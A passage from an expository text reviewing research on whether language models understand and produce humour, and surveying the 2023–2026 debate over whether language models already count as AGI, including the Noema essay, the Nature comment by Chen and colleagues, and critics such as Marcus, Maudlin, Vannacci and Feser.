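Zangari and Marcuzzo used such changes to test whether models understand puns or only recognise familiar ones. They replaced the key word of 200 puns in each of these three ways, and also with a random word. They then asked seven models, all released by early 2025, whether each sentence contained a pun. GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 59% of the sentences with changes like "prolong" and 33% of those with changes like "brag gone". Guessing would have given 50%. The models rejected at least about 80% of ordinary sentences, so they weren't calling everything a pun.

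Zangari and Marcuzzo also tested familiar patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In part of an older benchmark, 171 of the 173 sentences with patterns of this kind were puns, so a model could score well by spotting the pattern. They put together 1,200 sentences with the same patterns, of which only half were puns. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found 98% of the puns, but about 30% of the sentences it labelled as puns were not, compared with about 15% on the older benchmark.

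These results show that the older benchmark made models look better than they were, but they are less conclusive about whether models understand puns. Somebody who reads "brag gone" and recognises the intended joke might call it a bad pun, and Zangari and Marcuzzo accept that some of their labels are open to dispute. They suspect that the models similarly reconstruct the intended joke. But the models' reasons were often wrong as well. Native English speakers checked 80 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that in 66 it had relied on a meaning that the sentence didn't support, and in 50 it had paired words that don't sound enough alike. A text model receives words as tokens, without their sound or individual letters, which probably makes puns harder for it than other kinds of joke.

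An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, removed the wordplay from jokes but kept their question-and-answer form and silly subjects. ChatGPT still classed somewhat under half of them as jokes. When they also replaced the silly subjects, it classed none of them as jokes, so the form alone was not enough for it to class a text as a joke. Both experiments used old models, and the best models of 2026 may well do better.

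### Matching and explaining cartoon captions

Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, thousands of readers suggest one, and the editors choose three finalists. Hessel and colleagues made three tasks from 704 of these cartoons. In the matching task, a model must pick a cartoon's caption out of five finalists, four of which belong to other cartoons. In the ranking task, it must choose between a highly rated caption and a less successful one for the same cartoon. In the third task, it must explain the joke.

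One winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" To get the joke, a reader has to notice that the coffee mugs in the cartoon are enormous, know that people put milk in coffee and that milk comes from cows, and conclude that mugs that size would need a whole cow.

| | Matching | Ranking, by readers' ratings | Ranking, by editors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
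| GPT-3, five examples in the prompt | 57.2% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on the task | 75.1% | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4, five examples in the prompt | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

The people saw the cartoons, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 received written descriptions. This helped the models considerably, because people wrote the descriptions and included what was odd about the scene, which is half of the joke according to the incongruity theory. The human scores come from only three people, two of whom were among the researchers. The three did worse than GPT-4 at predicting the editors' choices, which suggests that this task partly measures familiarity with the magazine's taste.

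Other people compared pairs of explanations without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred GPT-4's explanation to GPT-3's 93% of the time, and a human explanation to GPT-4's 68% of the time. One of the researchers had written most of the human explanations, so GPT-4 was being compared with a careful specialist rather than an average reader. GPT-4's mistakes were often about who or what the joke referred to. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 explained the "modern architecture" as the hole rather than the cave.

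Explaining a well-known joke is much weaker evidence, since the explanation may be on the web along with the joke. Jentzsch and Kersting found ChatGPT's explanations accurate for 23 of 25 common jokes. They also gave it a failed joke it had written, "Why did the cookie go to the gym? To get a-cookie-dized." ChatGPT said this was a pun on "categorized" but did not point out that the joke makes no sense, which a person with a sense of humour would notice first.

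### Producing new jokes

In January 2023 Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, each time in a new conversation, and received 1,008 jokes. More than 90% were versions of the same 25, all of which are easy to find online. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field." Four jokes made up about half of the total. At these rates, two people who each asked for one joke had roughly a one in 13 chance of getting the same one.

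Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people mostly retell old jokes too. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, add that a vague request invites a stock answer. They gave 105 American online workers and ChatGPT 3.5 the same nine specific tasks. These included inventing a new meaning for the letters C.O.W., naming a lesser-known room in the White House, and telling a friend honestly how badly she sings. Another 200 people rated a random selection of the answers on a scale from 0 to 6 without knowing their source. ChatGPT averaged 2.63 and the workers 2.20. It did better than 63% to 87% of the workers, depending on the type of task.

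In a second experiment, Gorenz and Schwarz gave ChatGPT 50 headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and asked for 20 more in the same style. They found no sign that it had copied its headlines from elsewhere. On average, 217 students rated the real headlines 2.49 and ChatGPT's 2.37, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The highest-rated headline was ChatGPT's "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

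This is good evidence that a 2023 model could write new one-line jokes, because the raters did not know the source of each joke and nobody had picked out the best answers beforehand. The comparison with people is less impressive. All four averages are below the middle of the scale, so the typical joke from any source was not very funny. The workers were also ordinary people who received $2.58 for nine jokes, and few of them can have tried very hard. *The Onion*'s headlines are a tougher standard, though more students preferred them (49%) than preferred ChatGPT's (37%).

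Professional comedians were far less impressed. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024), 20 of them spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard. The comedians already used AI in their work, so they were probably more sympathetic than most. They found the models useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a scene, but many said they had to supply the funny parts themselves. One comedian compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". On a standard questionnaire about creative tools, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent, the models averaged 54.6.

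Some of this was due to the developers' restrictions. The models refused dark, sexual or offensive material, and one declined to write a comic monologue about Asian women but wrote one from the point of view of a white man. Length probably mattered as well, because a routine needs a point of view that holds for several minutes, while a headline needs only one idea. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compared stories by people and 12 language models and found that humour was the hardest quality to achieve. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT averaged 3.3 for humour, while the best model averaged 6.5. Each average comes from ten ratings, but the results fit the idea that GPT-3.5, which could match *The Onion* for a single line, struggled to be funny for longer.

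### Joke-writing contests in 2026

Newer models are better at writing jokes, though much of the evidence comes from other models' judgements. *HumorGen* (2026) had 15 models write jokes based on 50 news headlines, and a language model, Llama 3.3, chose the funnier joke in each pair. GPT-5 came first, winning 87% of its comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to write jokes came fourth, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, a general model about 17 times its size.

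Using a model as the judge is risky because it may favour the kinds of jokes that the contestants produce. *HumorRank* (2026), a similar contest between nine models, compared two judge models and found that they ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of contestants in the same order. In a separate study, when both jokes in a pair were funny, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. These results make the rankings more believable, but matching the level of agreement between people is a modest standard, since people often disagree about which of two funny jokes is better.

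*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a system that entered a joke-writing contest judged by people at SemEval, an annual set of competitions for language software. The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. It used language models to write many varied jokes for each task and a separate program to predict which one listeners would prefer. Its designers conclude that research should concentrate on choosing jokes for an audience rather than on writing them.

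### Judging what other people find funny

Choosing jokes for an audience remains difficult for general models. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cards Against LLMs* with the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which a player chooses the funniest of ten cards to fill a gap in a sentence. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 the cards from 4,947 rounds that people had played online. The models chose the same card as the player in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random choice and 19% for picking the most popular card.

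Two people with the same ten cards would often choose differently, so the low figures don't mean that the models were wrong more than 80% of the time. Fettach and colleagues could not measure how often this happens, but even a program trained on players' choices reached only 20%. But a good judge of an audience should at least know which cards people usually like, so disagreement among people doesn't explain why the models did worse than the simple popularity rule.

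The models agreed with one another more than with the players, in 21% to 45% of rounds depending on the pair, partly because they tended to favour certain card positions and topics. Grok 4 favoured the last card in the list and DeepSeek-V3.2 the third. All five models chose jokes about the body more often than people did, though GPT-5.2 only slightly, and all five chose fewer jokes about politics and identity. The position and topics of the cards predicted Grok 4's choice 36% of the time, without using the sentence the card was supposed to complete. These results are a good reason to be careful with contests that use one model to judge another.

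A model may do better after training on people's preferences. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) found that leading models were still worse than human experts at choosing the better of two *New Yorker* captions, but claims that a small amount of such training brought a model up to expert level. This result is narrow because it concerns the average taste of one magazine's readers. The comedians in Mirowski and colleagues' study have a harder task, because they adjust their material to the city, the room and what the audience can see of the person on stage. A model lacks this information unless somebody describes it.

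### Why apparent wit is weak evidence

The most obvious problem is that the training text is full of jokes, so telling the scarecrow joke shows only that a model can repeat it. The altered puns show that even a correct judgement of a joke may depend on the model having seen something similar. Gorenz and Schwarz searched the web for exact copies, which rules out verbatim repetition but not an old joke in new words.

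The audience also supplies much of the humour. In Cards Against Humanity, players get their cards at random, and some combinations are very funny because the players find a connection between the cards, even though the pack has no sense of humour. Readers can do the same with a language model's output, and may credit the model with an intention it didn't have, which is a form of the ELIZA effect. Turing said that machines often surprised him, and imagined a critic replying that the surprise was due to a creative act in his own mind. He answered that this is equally true when the surprise comes from a person or a book. Every joke likewise needs a listener to complete it, so laughter alone can't show how much of a joke came from the model.

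Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose that one in 20 of a model's jokes is really good. Someone who asks for 20 jokes has a 64% chance of getting at least one really good one to post online, and with 100 jokes the chance is over 99%. People who see only the post will greatly overestimate the model. Comedians also try out a lot of material and drop most of it, so selection isn't cheating in itself. But when a person chooses the joke, it is the person who judges what is funny. In the winning SemEval system, software made the choice, so the system deserves the credit on the loose reading of "GPT-3-style".

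Average ratings can also hide a lack of variety. A model that told only the scarecrow joke might get a respectable average from people who each saw it once. In Gorenz and Schwarz's first experiment, each person saw only three of ChatGPT's answers to each task, too few to notice if it kept returning to the same idea. People judge a friend's sense of humour over years, and they soon tire of hearing the same 25 jokes.

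Joke-writing can be a narrow skill. In *HumorGen*, a model with 7 billion parameters beat one with about 120 billion after special training, so success at writing jokes is a poor guide to a model's general ability. François Chollet similarly argues that enough practice can produce high skill at a fixed task without much intelligence.

### The case for wit as a marker

Jentzsch and Kersting mention that some researchers consider humour "AI-complete", meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could master it. The best argument for this view is that a new joke can draw on almost any subject, so a system that could reliably explain new jokes of all kinds would need very broad knowledge and the ability to combine it in unfamiliar ways. Explaining the caption about the cow requires knowledge of language, coffee and milk, and how large a mug ought to be. Other captions that Hessel and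 colleagues used depend on knowing who the chimpanzee researcher Jane Goodall is, or that many people distrust drug companies. A joke can also depend on what a character wrongly believes, or on what the listener was expecting.

A program that predicts the most likely next word can still be surprising, because what counts as likely depends on the text so far, and in a list of puns the likely ending is a surprising one. Some of the comedians thought otherwise, and concluded that language models could never be funny. Suppose a model that misses the pun gives "dragon" a probability of one in 50,000 after "Long fairy tales have a tendency to". Its penalty for that word is about 15.6 bits. A model that looks for a fairy-tale word that sounds like what long stories do might give "dragon" a probability of one in ten, for a penalty of 3.3 bits. Training on prediction therefore rewards getting the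 joke, as Gwern's argument would suggest. But a model that has memorised the pun does even better, so training rewards understanding only on jokes the model hasn't seen.

The argument for wit as a marker of general intelligence is sound for explaining unfamiliar jokes but weak for telling them. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in Hessel and colleagues' tasks and at many other things, as one would expect if explaining jokes draws on general abilities. But a model that explains jokes well may still lack abilities that jokes don't require, such as remembering last week's conversation. This may be one reason why the absence of humour from the main definitions of AGI is not a serious omission.

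### What a fair test would control for

A fair test would use unpublished jokes written after the model's training ended, mixed with versions in which the crucial word is changed. People would have to take the same test, so that a disputed case such as "brag gone" counts against a model only if most people reject it. When the test asks for explanations, the model should get the cartoon itself rather than a description that already mentions what is odd about it, and some of the items should not be jokes.

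Researchers testing joke-writing would need to fix in advance how many jokes the model may write and who chooses among them. They would collect many answers to each request and measure how much the answers differ. The raters shouldn't know which jokes are human, and the human writers should have a reason to try hard, such as a prize or their reputation. The test should also name the audience and use raters from it, because a model that has learned the average taste may do badly with a particular group, such as teenagers, surgeons or the residents of one city.

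Simple comparisons are useful too, such as Fettach and colleagues' popularity rule, which shows how well a program can do with no understanding of the joke. Without it, the models' 18% would have looked like modest success. Many tests are also too easy. GPT-4 Turbo was already choosing the better of two captions about 70% of the time, so the caption task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) requires a model to find one of the ten best captions for a cartoon among others ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th. Even those are fairly good, because each contest has thousands of entries.

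No experiment described here meets all of these conditions. The closest are Gorenz and Schwarz's for writing jokes and Hessel and colleagues' for explaining them, but both used models that are several years old.

### Producing jokes and being amused

In everyday speech, someone with a sense of humour also finds things funny. A system could recognise, explain, write and choose jokes well without ever being amused by them. Gorenz and Schwarz suggest that this may be true of ChatGPT, and that knowing the patterns of comedy may be enough to produce it. Their experiments can't confirm that ChatGPT isn't amused, because they measured how the raters felt about the jokes, not whether ChatGPT felt anything. Fettach and colleagues asked models to choose the funniest card, which a model could do with or without amusement. Asking a model whether it enjoyed a joke wouldn't help either, since its training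 text contains countless examples of people saying that they did.

Whether a language model can be amused is a question about consciousness, which these studies do not test. It matters for AGI only if being amused affects what a system can do. Turing made a similar point when he wrote that building a machine to enjoy strawberries and cream would be idiotic, but that being unable to enjoy things could contribute to other disabilities, such as difficulty in making friends with people. Several of the comedians similarly believed that good comedy depends on having lived through things and felt something about them. If they are right, models without feelings should keep writing worse material than the best human comedians, and audiences should be able to tell. If the difference disappears in fair tests, amusement was not necessary for the ability, but it would still be unknown whether models feel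 any.

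## The argument that language models are already AGI

In the prediction, imitation, learning and humour are signs that a future language model has become AGI. Some researchers think language models are already AGI and that most people have been slow to admit it. In 2023 they based this claim mainly on the range of things a single model could do. By 2026 they could also point to how well models did those things.

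### The *Noema* essay and the ENIAC analogy

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made an early version of the claim in March 2023. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* reported a long series of experiments with an unreleased version of GPT-4. They tested it on mathematics, programming, law and medicine, and on odd requests such as drawing a unicorn in code. They concluded that one could reasonably see the model as an early but incomplete AGI, though it planned badly and did not learn from experience.

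In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, published the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in the magazine *Noema*. They admitted that models such as ChatGPT invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But they expected people to recognise these models "decades from now" as the first true examples of AGI, just as people now recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

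Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models mark a step similar to the one computing took with ENIAC in 1945. An earlier machine, the Differential Analyzer, solved one family of equations. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but it could follow a sequence of instructions, repeat some of them, and choose what to do next according to an earlier result. That is enough for any calculation, given the time and memory. Later computers were vastly faster, but they were not needed for the step from one kind of calculation to all kinds.

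Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe five kinds of generality. The models could discuss any topic that people write about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages. They could also follow instructions for a task that no engineer had planned. For example, a user could define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, such as "give" and "take". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this last ability, called in-context learning, especially significant because it extends a model's range from what its training text contained to whatever someone can describe.

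On this view, a system can be general without being very good at anything. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Morris and colleagues' grid also separates generality from performance.

But a general system needs some minimum of skill, because a program that answered every question with a random sentence would have unlimited range and no intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig seem to accept this, since they claim that models "perform competently" at almost any task with measurable results that people can pose and answer in words. They don't say how well a model must perform to count as competent.

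Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernie Davis disputed this claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They argued that the models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess, or cross-examine a hostile witness. The arithmetic objection was fair at the time but is now out of date, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics two years later.

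Marcus and Davis also argued that a tool can have many uses without being intelligent. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games and scientists developed the web for sharing papers, but people later found many other uses for both. This comparison is weaker because somebody had to write new software for each new use of a graphics chip, whereas a language model can start on a new task as soon as someone describes it.

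The ENIAC analogy has a different problem, because "general-purpose" has an exact meaning for computers. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, observed that Turing had a clear idea of universality in computation but might not have applied it to intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention that a neural network can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate, but the mathematics behind this shows only that suitable weights exist, and training on text may not find them.

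The analogy also depends on what happens later. ENIAC keeps its place in history because later computers did the same kind of thing better. If the first undisputed AGI is a much-improved language model, historians may well trace it back to the models of the early 2020s. If it works on a different principle, those models will look more like the Differential Analyzer. Marcus and Davis made a similar point when they wrote that nobody can know the route before reaching the finish line.

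### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

Language models are trained for one task, predicting text, so proponents must explain why the result should be general. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it leads to a much broader capacity. The phrase imitates "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for a problem whose fast solution would give them fast solutions to a whole class of others.

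In Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas argues that a good model of language has to include a rough model of everything people can see, hear, feel or do, because they use language to tell one another about all of it. He cites a 2023 experiment in which a language model, given only written descriptions such as a colour's numerical code, estimated how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches or tastes would seem to people. Its estimates generally correlated well with human judgements, and larger models did better.

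This is Gwern's argument about prediction with a stronger conclusion, which may be too strong. Musser points out that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. So in humans, these abilities don't depend on language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. That could be right, since a system might acquire reasoning by learning to predict text even if people acquire it another way.

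The greater difficulty is that people don't write everything down. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, mentioned a finding by law professors that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributed this to the models learning from written judgments, which often leave out the judges' decisive reasons. Text prediction alone also did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Language looks like a very good start towards general ability, but "complete" implies that nothing else is necessary.

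### The comment in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) gave the argument its fullest form in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* that February. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They explain this as sufficient breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

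They set no exact threshold for "sufficient", because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. Instead they compare systems with clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at sums. They then remove four requirements that they think people wrongly impose on machines:

- Perfection. Even experts make mistakes in their own fields.
- Universality. No person can do every cognitive task, and an octopus can control eight arms independently, which no person can do.
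- Human likeness. The human brain may be only one of several designs that produce intelligence.
- Superintelligence. A system can match people without surpassing them.

The positive case is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, as a doctor does when diagnosing an illness from its symptoms. We infer that other people understand from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way, and they sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarises in an article for the University of California.

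| Tier | Evidence | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed, and few people meet it either |

For the lowest tier, they could cite a study by colleagues at their university in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have already provided. For example, few people have won a medal at a mathematics olympiad, but we accept that the rest can think without asking for proof.

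### Their answers to the main objections

Chen and colleagues reply to many objections, including that models are only stochastic parrots. In several replies, they describe a person, real or imagined, who has the same limitation as the model but is clearly intelligent.

Language models state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and are often sure of them, so errors don't rule out intelligence. However, one commenter on Daily Nous pointed out a practical difference between the two kinds of error. A professor can usually say where her knowledge is shaky, and colleagues can check whether she is right about that, whereas he thought a language model's lapses were unpredictable.

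One objection is that language models need far more examples than children do. A reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply is good if intelligence means present ability, but not if it means efficiency in learning, as Chollet holds.

Critics say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, such as what would happen to ice cream if the freezer lost power. Language models can answer many such questions. Critics who meant an inner picture of the world, rather than the answers it would make possible, will feel that this reply doesn't address their objection.

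In response to the objection that language models lack a body, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and imagine an alien known only by radio. Will Conner, another of the commenters, found the comparison with Hawking illegitimate because Hawking had a body and pursued his own aims. He also thought it missed why people care about bodies, which is that an intelligent system may need to respond to feedback from its surroundings. That reason is somewhat weaker now, because a model also gets feedback when it plays an unfamiliar video game or runs a program and reads the error message.

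Chen and colleagues' answer about goals is their weakest. They accept that models don't start projects of their own, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. An oracle that was always right would certainly be intelligent in some sense. But Conner suggests that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, and Chen and colleagues do little to show that it doesn't. Their answer also can't satisfy definitions of AGI that require autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's charter and Bennett's artificial scientist.

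### Whether the inference carries over from people to models

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected on Daily Nous that we know more about other people than how they behave. When we buy fruit, he argues, a glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be enough if we knew that a large team had spent years making convincing imitations. He thinks it is similarly relevant that engineers built the language model and that it never grew up or went to school.

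Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warned in 2023 that passing a professional exam means less for a model than for a person. Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose 90% of people with a lawyer's broad competence pass a certain exam, and only 5% of people without it do. A pass then multiplies the odds that someone is competent by 18 (0.90 / 0.05), so even odds become 18 to 1. Now suppose a model has trained on thousands of similar questions and would pass 60% of the time without the broad competence. The same pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (0.90 / 0.60).

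This is a reason to use better tests rather than to ignore behaviour. If the questions are so unfamiliar that a model without the competence would pass only 5% of the time, a pass is as strong evidence of competence for a model as it is for a person. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which appeared seven months after the comment, are closer to this kind of evidence than exam results are, though it is unclear how much the model had trained on similar games.

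Part of the difficulty is defining "unfamiliar". One contributor to Leiter Reports thought that language models only interpolate between examples they have seen and do not extrapolate beyond them. He added that most human work, including in science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction does not hold outside toy examples. If a text has just 50 features, such as topic, tone and grammar, each with two possible values, there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations. That is about a thousand trillion, several thousand times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training. A model therefore constantly receives new combinations, and almost any success can count as extrapolation or interpolation, depending on the definition.

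Better tests would not satisfy Maudlin, because he refuses to infer intelligence from output alone, however good it is. He thinks we call others intelligent because we believe they do something suitably similar to what we do. His main argument uses a giant look-up table like Block's, which again shows that good output does not guarantee intelligence in principle, but leaves open whether it is good evidence of intelligence in machines that could exist. Maudlin's standard suggests looking at how models produce their answers.

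Researchers have begun to do this. The contributor who questioned interpolation pointed to Anthropic's work on induction heads, small mechanisms that form inside language models during training. If a prompt contains the made-up name "Vorple Quint" and later the word "Vorple" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Vorple" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Quint". This works for names that never occurred in training, so the induction head is using a general procedure, not a stored phrase. The procedure is very simple, though, and far from a lawyer's reasoning.

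The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci raised a related objection in a later letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026). He argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. We have to explain human behaviour by intelligence because we don't fully know how human minds work. But we know that language models work by statistically predicting tokens, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that this mechanism could not fully account for.

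No computer program could meet this condition, because everything a program does follows from its code, its stored numbers and its input. Yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. The argument would also mean that people no longer counted as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. And "it predicts tokens" describes the task a model performs without explaining how it performs it. Bergen says of the systems that "we do not understand why we were successful", which is hard to reconcile with having a complete explanation of them.

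In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the question doesn't call for an inference. He compares AI to stage magic. We don't weigh evidence on whether the magicians Penn and Teller have supernatural powers, because we know they use sleight of hand and illusion, which can only simulate magic. Feser argues that computers, similarly, can only simulate intelligence, however convincing the results, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He says Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish real intelligence from a good simulation, since both would meet it, just as pyrite would count as gold if "gold" meant any yellow metal.

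The claim about symbols is Searle's, and Feser's version has the same strengths and weaknesses as the Chinese room argument. Feser's magic analogy adds less than it seems to, because for many abilities simulating the result is the same as producing it. An assistant who appears to be sawn in half is still in one piece, but a model that proves a theorem has produced a real proof.

However, Feser makes a good point about the definition of intelligence. Chen and colleagues define it by "cognitive" tasks, which is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". Feser proposes that intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. On that account, mathematics and science are results of intelligence rather than what it consists of. Anyone who accepts his definition can deny that a language model is intelligent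 whatever it achieves, but most definitions of AGI require only the achievements. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the disagreement to a dispute over functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do.

### Benchmarks and flexible competence

Marcus returned to the subject in 2026 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus), a longer version of their short response in *Nature*. The paper argues that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with general intelligence. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train for it. General intelligence should also produce reliable performance when the goals shift, information is missing, or the situation is new.

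Quattrociocchi and colleagues support this with an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings. The researchers conclude that the same behaviour can come from different processes, and that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has good judgement.

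The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The researchers discovered the difference, which easier cases had hidden, by observing what the models did when the evidence was poor. This again suggests that the remedy for misleading tests is more varied tests. Their other example, in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people and could do so with new photographs, supports the same point. The reason nobody credits pigeons with general intelligence is that they fail at so many other things.

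Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its workers and equipment, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This forecast depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work as well as on what the models can do. Citing it also seems inconsistent with their complaint that other people have redefined AGI in economic terms. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence and not part of it, which seems more consistent.

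Still, the general warning about benchmarks is sound. Two of the three items in the expert tier involve solving set problems with clear answers. A person who can solve them usually has many other, untested abilities, but a model may not if its abilities are uneven.

### Whether uneven ability rules out generality

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the problem. In people, one skill often predicts ability at similar skills, but an AI system may answer a question perfectly and then struggle with the same question in different words. The Leiter Reports discussion includes a simple case. Models asked for a picture of a possum with five labelled body parts could draw the animal and add five labels, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. (The person who replied expected developers to fix this within one to three years.)

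Krakauer's common factor does not contradict this, because a model can beat its rivals on most benchmarks and still answer wrongly when asked where a possum's ear is.

People disagree about what uneven abilities imply. A commenter in the forum discussion *AGI is Here* considers a system narrow if there is even one computer task that a typical person can do and it can't, and suggests testing this by requiring the system to beat half of the human participants at every task. But hardly any person could pass such a test. If 20 tasks were unrelated, only about one person in a million (1 in 2²⁰) would be in the better half at all of them. Real abilities are related, so more people would pass, but a test with hundreds of tasks would still exclude nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues are therefore right to reject universality as a requirement.

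Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, by contrast, accepts that language models are already AGI, but qualifies the term with "jagged" and "operational". The qualified term is a reasonable description of the models, but it leaves open whether a jagged AGI is what people mean by AGI.

Lacking knowledge is different from lacking the ability to learn. A mathematician who knows no chemistry could learn it in a few years, but a model that keeps nothing from one month to the next can't fill its gaps in this way. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), who believes that AGI has arrived, contrasts the "prodigious immediate generality" of large models with the eventual generality of a diligent person.

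One Daily Nous commenter compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss, and thought that such patients can still be generally intelligent. This seems right if general intelligence means breadth and depth, but such a patient could not do most jobs without help. Much cognitive work takes weeks or months and depends on what people learn along the way. A system without lasting memory, or a good substitute for it, will therefore have difficulty doing "almost all" the cognitive tasks that a human can, as Chen and colleagues' starting definition requires.

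### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition. Traditionally the complaint has been about sceptics. Musser recalls that after each advance, such as programs that won at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary to keep machines and people apart. Marcus and Davis made the accusation against the other side, calling the *Noema* essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They had asked Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, what he thought of the essay, and took his diplomatic reply as agreement that it had lowered the bar. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that more recent claims also rely on weaker definitions, which they connect with commercial incentives.

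The early history supports Marcus and Davis against the essay. Goertzel's 2005 book was about AI at the human level and beyond, so the idea included human-level ability as well as breadth. But the term was never used strictly. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) says the language models of its time were not a credible approximation to "human-level AGI", a phrase that would be redundant if AGI always meant the human level.

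Quattrociocchi and colleagues overstate how settled the older meaning of AGI was. They appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition, which sets no threshold for AGI. They consider broad sets of tests insufficient, yet they also appeal to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose AGI score comes from such a set. Current systems may well lack the flexibility they want, but the historical definitions don't establish how much flexibility AGI requires.

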